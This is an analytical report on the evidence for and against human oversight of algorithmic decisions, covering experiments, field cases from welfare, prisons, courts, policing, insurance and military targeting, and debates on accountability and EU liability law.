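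Wilson and colleagues tested a method closer to the bias training that many employers offer. Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening the CVs, and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so a larger experiment is needed before anyone relies on the test.

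Another common suggestion is to make the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's, so that she can compare the two and look more closely where they disagree. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, physicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

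In the study of rare blood diseases, physicians answered once before they saw the model's output, but misleading output still led some of them to change to a worse answer. At Jobindex, recruiters produced their most balanced lists when they searched for candidates after looking at the AI's recommendations. Judging a case before seeing the AI's output may help some reviewers, but there is little evidence that it reliably stops them from following the AI's errors.

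### How far do the results apply to real reviewers?

Most of these experiments took away the main advantage a human reviewer can have, which is information the system lacks. In the Commission's experiment, the professionals and the AI had the same few facts about each applicant. A real loan officer may have payslips and can telephone the applicant to ask about an unpaid bill. The hiring and banking professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed afterwards also saw their ability to assess individual circumstances as a strength. Consistent with this, the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Experiments in which people and AI answer the same question from the same data probably underestimate what a well-informed reviewer could do.

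The stakes were also low. The professionals in the Commission's experiment earned about €5 on average, and Wilson's participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes. None of them had a legal duty to review the output, and none could lose a job over a mistake. A real reviewer has more reason to be careful, but may also find it safer to approve an output than to explain overriding it. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger, so override rates in real agencies are important evidence too. In medicine, most of the randomised trials of language models used written cases, and doctors may behave differently with a patient in front of them.

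Errors were probably also easier to catch in the experiments than they are at work because they were more frequent. After an initial run of correct answers, the simulated mammogram system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and GPT-4 was wrong in at least a fifth of the radiologists' cases. A reviewer who meets an error once in 200 files has much less reason to keep looking, and she has probably confirmed many correct outputs that day.

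Many of the experiments used older models, including GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes at many tasks, but that makes a reviewer's job harder. If a lender's system errs in 1% of yes-or-no cases and the reviewer catches 40% of those errors, she must wrongly reverse fewer than about one in 250 of its correct decisions, or her review will add more errors than it removes.

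## What happens in practice where a person must approve the output?

In Poland, employment counsellors changed fewer than 1% of the categories a computer proposed for unemployed people. American judges often depart from risk scores. Neither practice has reliably improved decisions. The clearest evidence of staff resisting wrong scores comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where workers had their own information about each family.

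### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their supposed employment potential. Of the 24 answers it used, eight, such as age and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. The counsellor could change the resulting profile. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third profile, which shut them out of most forms of help, and they had no right of appeal.

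Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile assigned by the program in 0.58% of cases. Nearly half the counsellors had done so at least once, so many knew how to override the program but seldom did.

Overriding took more effort than agreeing. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw an on-screen reminder that the system recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 answers.

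The override rate misses some of the counsellors' influence, because they also chose what to enter. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's only problem was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. A later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) similarly reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

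The low override rate is a concern because the program was probably inaccurate. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) concluded that the program failed basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. Poland withdrew the program after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for collecting the data.

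### Prisons in Catalonia

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff interview the inmate and enter up to 43 risk factors, and the software rates the risk as low, medium or high. The rating informs decisions on parole and temporary leave. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 100 of the 750 daily users are "validators", who decide whether the rating fits the information their colleagues entered.

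Jordi Camps, the official in charge of rehabilitation, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' rating matched the software's in at least 95% of cases. This is his estimate, and there seems to be no published count to check it against. Camps also said that human review allowed staff to remove any cultural or ethnic bias from the predictions (Planas Bou, 2021, *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir a qué presos concede*).

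If validators change only 5% of ratings, they cannot correct many errors. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compared RisCanvi's predictions with what inmates released in 2019 did over the next five years. The software missed 84% of those who went back to prison for a new offence and wrongly flagged 5% of those who did not. Overall, 28.5% of its predictions were wrong. Even if validators had changed 5% of these predictions and been right every time, 23.5% would still have been wrong.

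No validator could have caught all of these errors, because nobody can know for certain who will reoffend. The model Singh and Castillo proposed missed far fewer reoffenders (31%), but it wrongly flagged 28% of people who did not reoffend, so its overall accuracy was about the same. RisCanvi's many misses also reflect the choice of cut-offs, which favour a low rate of false alarms, according to *Informe Tiresias* (2024), Dribia Data Research's audit of the algorithm.

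Neither study shows whether the validators' changes helped. To find out, a researcher would need each inmate's rating before and after validation, and the inmate's later record. That comparison would still leave out people whom staff never assessed in time. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 79% of the prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, so staff had no current rating to correct.

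Spanish police seem to behave much like the Catalan validators. They use a program called VioGén to rate the danger to victims of domestic violence, and the New York Times reported in 2024 that they accepted its rating about 95% of the time. According to the Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a high rating brings police patrols and, in extreme cases, round-the-clock protection, while a low one brings mainly follow-up calls. An officer who accepts a rating that is too low may leave a woman without protection she needs.

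### Facial recognition in London

Green uses police trials in London as an example of officers following incorrect advice from a machine, but the original figures are more mixed. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials in which the Metropolitan Police's cameras compared passers-by with a list of wanted people. In their 2019 report, they counted 42 matches they could assess. Officers rejected 16 and considered 26 credible enough to act on. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom eight were the right person and 14 were not.

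The officers exercised some judgment, rejecting 38% of the matches. But most of the people they stopped had been misidentified, so the officers were still far too trusting. Nobody established whether the 16 rejected matches were correct. Even if all 16 were false, the officers caught only about half of the system's errors.

The Metropolitan Police called the report negative and unbalanced. It preferred to measure false matches as a share of all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%. That figure helps a passer-by judge the chance of being flagged by mistake. But an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know how often matches are wrong, and most matches in these trials were wrong.

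### Judges who depart from risk scores

According to Green, American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, usually for the worse. He says they detain people whom the algorithm would release, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Two of the studies he cites support parts of this, but they examine different decisions and reach slightly different conclusions.

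Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined bail in Kentucky. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could override it. After the law took effect, judges released more people without cash bail, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, partly because judges in whiter counties changed their behavior more. The same judge was also more likely to override the default for a Black defendant with a moderate score than for a similar white defendant.

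In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whose scores were high because young people reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so the judges may have been applying the law as intended, even though these overrides would count as mistakes if the only aim were to predict crime.

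Stevenson and Doleac also found some evidence that racial gaps grew in the Virginia courts that used the scores most. In Kentucky, by contrast, the overrides widened the gap. If Virginia judges had followed the scores more closely, the gap might have grown further.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examined whether judges in one bail system made better decisions than an algorithm when they overrode it. Ninety percent of the judges did worse, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

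### What the Allegheny staff had

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A program uses county records to give each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. An investigation is the default for the highest scores, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

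After the county introduced the program, a technical fault corrupted some of its inputs, so staff saw wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Staff used the program, since their decisions moved closer to its scores after it was introduced. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

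The staff had several advantages. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the program did not take into account. They could look up the family's records themselves, so they might notice that a low score didn't fit a long history of reports. They had also screened calls before the program existed, so they knew how to do the job without it.

The Allegheny staff had advantages over the Polish counsellors, who had a few minutes and a questionnaire, and the London officers, who had little more than the two images the software had already compared. The study couldn't determine which advantage mattered most. It was probably the caller's account, which gave staff new information that the fault could not have affected.

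The fault may also have been relatively easy to notice, because a score that ignores part of a family's history looks odd to someone who has just read that history. A consistent bias against poor families would look normal because every score would contain it.

Some evidence suggests that the staff also reduced a more persistent problem, racial disparity. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, analysed four years of decisions in the same county. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the algorithm's limits. A smaller gap does not prove that they made the right decision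 about each child, and the study's results on accuracy were more mixed.

### Insurers' doctors

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare a patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna considered acceptable for it. If they didn't match, a doctor signed the denial. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

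Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and helped pay doctors faster. It also said PxDx did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment. But a patient could still be left with the bill, and none of these points shows that a doctor read the file.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors approved denials without reading the files, but much weaker evidence that the denials were wrong. If the program rejected only claims for tests that the policy plainly excluded, a careful doctor might have confirmed nearly all the denials. To find out, somebody would have to carefully review a random sample of them. Appeals are a poor substitute because patients with small bills often don't bother to appeal.

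### Targets in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew from checking a sample that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the main check was often that the target was a man.

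If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking whether a target was male would have caught very few of these errors, because most men in Gaza were not militants.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack would comply with international law and army rules. Both accounts could be partly true, because the army described what analysts were supposed to do and the officers described what happened in practice. The 20-second figure comes from people with direct knowledge, but nobody outside the army can verify it because no public records show how long the reviews took or how many targets analysts rejected.

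Even less is known about the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in March that American forces were using AI tools to sift through large amounts of data. He said humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. The Washington Post reported that Maven, a military system that incorporated Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. There seem to be no public figures on how long officers spent on each suggestion or how many they rejected.

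At the start of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed well over a hundred people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target data. Whether an AI system proposed the school as a target has not been established. Either way, the case shows a limit of human approval, because an officer who checks a target against the same outdated data will probably approve it, however long she takes. The Allegheny staff, by contrast, could compare the records with the caller's account.

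### What an override rate can show

Suppose three offices each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the reviewers in each override the system ten times:

| Office | System's errors | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| C | 12 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

Offices A, B and C all have an override rate of 1%. Office A has excellent reviewers and a good system. Office B's reviewers let through 190 of the system's 200 errors, and Office C would have done better without any reviewers. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers who reject 30% of outputs may be catching a bad system's errors or rejecting a good system's correct outputs.

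The rate also depends on which cases reach a reviewer. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), based on interviews at German lenders, describes a traffic-light system. Green means approval and red means refusal, and front-desk staff can't decide these clear cases themselves. Risk analysts review the yellow cases and can consider circumstances the system handles badly, such as a temporary fall in income during parental leave. A bank could truthfully report that its analysts often depart from the system's assessment, even if nobody had reviewed most of the refusals.

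A judge can also agree with a tool by coincidence. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a new tool for assessing risk at sentencing. Suppose a tool recommends leniency in 80% of cases, and a judge who never reads it is also lenient in 80% of cases. If her decisions are unrelated to its recommendations, the two will agree in 68% of cases, and someone reading the court's records might conclude that she usually follows the tool.

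The most useful additional evidence is the error rate among the outputs that reviewers accepted. An organisation can measure it by having someone decide a random sample of these cases afresh, without seeing the system's answers. In a sample of 100 accepted cases, the checker would find about 19 errors at Office B and probably none at Office A. At Office C, she would find only about one, so she would also need to check the overrides, all of which were wrong.

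The time spent on each case also helps, mainly by identifying decisions made too quickly for anyone to have read the file, such as in one second. Ten minutes doesn't prove that anyone read it, so the record should also show what the reviewer opened. Breaking down the override rate by group would have revealed part of the problem in Kentucky.

Outcomes are the best test when available. London officers learned whether a match was right soon after they stopped someone. A judge who detains a defendant and a loan officer who refuses an applicant get no such feedback. Researchers can partly get around this by comparing similar defendants who came before stricter and more lenient judges.

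Green argues that calls for more overrides give the appearance of quality control, even though people tend to override algorithms badly. He argues that an agency that expects to correct a large share of a system's outputs should improve the system or stop using it. A target for overrides would be worse, since staff could meet it by reversing decisions at random.

### Has anyone compared decisions with and without a mandate?

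No published study seems to compare the quality of decisions before and after a human oversight mandate took effect, or between similar organisations with and without one. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in public benefits, found little research even on what human oversight should look like in practice. *El Estado algorítmico* argues that the AI Act's oversight mandate is ineffective in practice, using VioGén and RisCanvi as examples. But it relies on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents. The Act's oversight duties for such systems have not yet begun to apply, so these cases can show problems the mandate will face but not its effects.

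The Kentucky study compares decisions before and after a law gave judges a score. Judges made the decisions in both periods, so the study can't show what would have happened if the score alone had determined them.

In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received an algorithm's risk assessment in a random selection of bail cases and decided the others without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues compared both groups of decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The assessment did not make the judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judges with the algorithm would have made the decisions worse.

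A rule requiring a judge to decide would therefore probably have worked better in Dane County than leaving bail to the algorithm. But in the bail system that Angelova and colleagues studied, nine in ten judges made decisions worse when they overrode the algorithm. The two studies used different algorithms and methods, so their results may differ for reasons other than the judges. In the Allegheny studies, which also compared staff with an algorithm, staff resisted some faulty scores and narrowed a racial gap.

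In all these studies, making the decision was already part of people's jobs, and most had done it before they had the algorithm. An organisation that appoints reviewers only because a law requires them may choose less experienced people and give them less time. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish program, found that policy, the organisation, professional factors and the technology all shaped how well frontline staff could oversee it. A mandate might therefore have different effects in two offices that use the same software.

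## Can a human oversight rule do harm?

An oversight rule that fails to catch errors may seem merely useless. Green argues that it can be harmful, because people who trust a safeguard stop asking whether the system should be in use at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't reliably do the checking that oversight rules assume.
2. The rules still lead officials, courts and the public to accept algorithms they would otherwise distrust.
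3. When such an algorithm does harm, the blame falls on the front-line worker who had to check it, and less of it reaches the officials who chose it or the company that built it.
4. Oversight rules therefore create a false sense of security and weaken accountability.

The claims about checking, acceptance and blame are empirical, but only the one about checking has much research behind it. The conclusion also assumes that those who choose a system should be accountable for it, which few people would dispute.

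### How strong is the evidence?

Experiments and field studies largely support the claim about checking. Green explains that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Green acknowledges an exception in the Allegheny hotline staff, who had information the algorithm lacked. The evidence is a good reason not to assume that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight fails everywhere.

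Green relies mainly on officials' statements to support the claim that oversight makes doubtful systems acceptable. Allegheny County's human services department wrote that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. Green objects that agencies can promote an algorithm as better than people and then defend it by pointing to the people who check it.

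These statements show that human oversight is a convenient defence, but not that the agencies would have given up their algorithms without it. Michigan ran its fraud program with no human involved, so some agencies evidently don't need the reassurance. A proper test of the claim would compare which algorithms agencies adopt with and without an oversight rule, and nobody seems to have done that.

### Two courts that accepted risk scores

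Court rulings are better evidence than press statements because judges must give reasons for allowing a tool. Green argues that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin excused the weaknesses of risk scores by pointing to judges' discretion.

The Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) gives him limited support. The trial judge sentenced Malenchik, a habitual offender, to six years, two of them suspended, for receiving stolen property, and mentioned his high scores on two questionnaires, one about the risk of reoffending and one about substance dependence. The supreme court deferred to the "sound discernment and discretion of trial judges" in weighing such scores, but it also reviewed the research and found the questionnaires reliable enough to consider. It said judges could use the scores to decide how an offender serves a sentence, for example on probation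 or in treatment, but should not use them to determine its length. The court may have misjudged the research, but it believed the tools worked and did not rely on judges' discretion alone.

Green's reading fits the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016) much better. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge cited the rating, among other reasons, when he ruled out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five of supervision. He objected that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret.

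The supreme court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS score without finding that it was accurate. Nobody had completed a study of how well COMPAS worked for people in Wisconsin, research from elsewhere conflicted, and the court said it was in no position to judge that research. The court ruled that the score could not determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was, and could not be the deciding factor in whether he could live safely under supervision in the community. It said that a sentence resting mainly on the score would raise constitutional problems. The judge's discretion therefore made it lawful to use a tool of uncertain accuracy, which is what Green says oversight does.

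The court also required reports to warn judges about the secrecy, the missing Wisconsin study, possible bias against minorities and the need to keep the tool up to date. The court had little reason to expect these warnings to have much effect. Loomis's own report had already said that risk scores were not intended to determine whether an offender is imprisoned, but the judge still cited the score when he ruled out probation.

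Green sees a contradiction in the ruling, because a score is useful only if it changes some decisions. This argument is a little too quick, since a score can influence a decision as one reason among several without determining it. But the court also relied on the trial judge's assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That assurance is weak evidence, because people in research Green cites did not notice how an algorithm had changed their decisions.

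Even *Loomis* doesn't show that oversight harmed defendants by letting in a system that would otherwise have stayed out of the courtroom. Nobody proposed that COMPAS should sentence people by itself. Without the score, the same judge would have sentenced Loomis with less information, and the court worried that too many criminal justice decisions already rested on intuition.

### The moral crumple zone

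*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so it handed control to the pilots, and the computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could make the plane stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but one of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled it up.

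The aircraft's design made this mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his control stick, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

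The French investigators listed several causes, including poor training and how the aircraft's systems gave feedback, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, so they had little practice at taking over when the automation shut off. Although they had enough height to recover and Elish doesn't claim they were blameless, she objects that they took most of the public blame for an accident that other people's decisions had made more likely.

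A Paris appeal court has since found Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that the court held that the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with the icing and with inadequate pilot training. A lower court had cleared both companies in 2023, and Insurance Journal, in *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), expects the legal battle to continue. The ruling supports Elish's view of who controlled the risk. It also shows that blame can move from operators back to organisations, although here it took 17 years and the pilots were dead and could not be tried.

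Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take the blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the lawsuits blamed the manufacturer, not the technicians. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had spent months on them. Elish expects operators to be most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

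Green describes a case closer to oversight mandates. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers deserved some blame, since checking the match was their job. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time. In 2024 the city, rather than the officers, paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based solely on a facial recognition match.

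An oversight mandate could make such blame-shifting easier by specifying in advance who should have caught the error. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) argues that reviewers are given responsibility for decisions without the corresponding power. Its example is a social network's content moderator, who sees only the posts that an AI system has flagged but not removed, and who must tick boxes that fit the company's policy. If the system misses a dangerous post, she never sees it.

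### Humanwashing

A company may also advertise human oversight to make a system look safer than it is. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its environmental record. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" misleads people because it comes from robotics. A robot's sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, and an operator can be part of that loop. A system that scores loan applications normally has no such loop. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping her informed. A company can therefore use the phrase to suggest control when its employee just receives a copy of the result.

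The paper proposes asking how the person affects decisions and what evidence shows it. If the person has no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. The test is useful, but it could be unfair to an official whose job is to listen to people and explain decisions, unless a proper hearing counts as an effect. The paper is an argument about language and doesn't measure how common humanwashing is, so it adds a plausible mechanism to Green's case but little new evidence.

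### Who is liable for a missed error?

The person the public blames may not be the one who has to pay. Suppose a hospital's AI system and the radiologist who reviews the scan both miss a tumour, and by the time another doctor finds it, the patient needs much harsher treatment. Under the EU's AI Act, the hospital is the deployer and the software company is the provider. But the Act doesn't directly regulate liability, as Corrêa and colleagues note, so a patient in the EU has to rely on other laws.

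If the radiologist was careless, the patient can usually claim against the hospital, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. The hospital may also be at fault, for instance if it allowed only 20 seconds for each scan. In some countries the radiologist may be personally liable, and the software's matching result would not necessarily excuse her. But if the tumour was so faint that most careful radiologists would have missed it, probably nobody at the hospital was negligent, and the patient could only try to claim against the software company.

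The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes that claim easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient would have to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the company was careless. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that she has shown to be likely.

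The directive also limits how far the company can escape liability by blaming the radiologist. A manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The company would therefore owe the patient full compensation, though it might later recover part of it from the hospital. Its better defence would be that the software wasn't defective, because the company sold it as an aid for radiologists and nobody should expect such an aid to find every tumour. The patient could reply that the company should have foreseen how heavily radiologists would rely on it. An oversight requirement can still help a provider by lowering the standard of safety that people expect from its product.

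The directive would not help Ana, the applicant whose bank wrongly refused her a loan, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. Under the GDPR, she could claim compensation from the bank for harm caused by a breach, such as an unlawful automated decision. The CJEU held in 2024 that a company can't escape this liability simply by blaming an employee who failed to follow its instructions. But if a clerk considered Ana's application properly and made an honest mistake, there may have been no breach, and her claim would be weaker than if the clerk had approved the automated refusal without reviewing it.

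A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people whose claims depended on proving fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

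The withdrawal matters less for decisions that a person reviewed. The proposal's preamble excluded cases in which a person assessed an AI system's advice before acting, on the ground that a victim could trace the harm to that person in the ordinary way. The radiologist's patient would therefore probably have gained nothing from the proposal. The *Humanwashing* paper criticises this exclusion for giving companies an incentive to say that a human was in the loop without explaining what the human did. A claimant might have argued that a clerk who clicks "confirm" has not assessed anything, but the claimant would have had to prove it.

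Reviewers can also face criminal charges. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had not recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down, and police concluded that she had probably been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only person convicted, although Uber's engineering decisions had contributed to the crash along with her neglect.

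### The case for keeping a person involved

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this evidence, because their case doesn't rest only on accuracy. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who notices that a student keeps failing and talks to him. She learns that he is looking after his siblings and gives him longer deadlines. A grading system might have marked all his work correctly and still have treated him badly. Green himself cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and felt dehumanised when an algorithm evaluated them. A woman who is about to lose her benefits may reasonably want to explain herself to somebody who can understand what losing them means, even if the decision stays the same. This is a strong reason to require a real hearing, but it can't justify having a reviewer who never opens the file.

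Another reason is accountability. Corrêa and colleagues note that the law imposes liability both to compensate victims and to deter bad conduct. An AI system can't pay compensation or fear a penalty, but a company can, even if it employs no reviewer. The reviewer is therefore most useful as a witness. A court can ask her what she read, how long she took and whether she was free to decide differently. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam won because the company couldn't show what its reviewers had contributed. The drivers could not have made that argument if the law had disregarded human involvement, so the legal test exposed token oversight in their case.

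Even poor oversight may be better than none. Suppose a benefits system wrongly cuts off 100 families. A reviewer who restores payments to only 15 of them still does more good than harm if she makes few new mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues recognise that reviewers may lack time or knowledge and may rely too much on the system, but still consider the extra safeguard preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view.

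Without a duty to review, an agency that wants to save money could keep the software and dismiss the reviewers, and the 15 families would lose their income too. Green doesn't propose this. He rejects both leaving decisions to algorithms and banning governments from ever using them, and wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. That would be compatible with keeping a right to human review.

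### Disagreements about facts and about values

The main factual dispute is what would happen without the reviewer. Suppose that without her, the 100 wrongful decisions would cause a scandal and the agency would improve its software until it made only 40. The reviewer, who leaves 85 errors in place, would then do harm by making the system look tolerable. If the agency would have changed nothing, she prevents 15 errors and Green's objection is much weaker. The answer probably differs between agencies and may depend on how visible the errors are, because a wrongful arrest attracts reporters more easily than a slightly low credit score does.

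Better evidence would not settle how much a hearing is worth, because people could agree on the error rates and still disagree about whether a hearing justifies more errors. If a lender's system made 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases by itself, and 60 when every applicant could first put her case to a loan officer, some people would accept the ten extra mistakes to treat applicants with respect. Others would be more concerned about the ten people who received the wrong decision.

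Some of Green's objections are also about values. He argues that no form of human oversight could make Detroit's use of facial recognition appropriate, partly because the system is usually wrong, but also because it violates civil liberties and the police use it almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects. Even if officers caught every false match, the other two objections would remain.

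## What would make oversight effective, and can it be tested?

Better measurement of whether a particular reviewer catches a particular system's errors could settle part of the dispute over human oversight. The main laws don't require such measurement. They mostly require overseers to have things such as training and authority, on the assumption that these will make them effective.

### Four conditions

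Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if, and only if, she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A broken stop button doesn't give her this power, and neither does an office where colleagues ignore whatever she enters.
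- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve.
- Self-control: she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it through. Someone who has hardly slept may lack self-control, as may someone whose mind wanders because watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might use his power to mark down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly.

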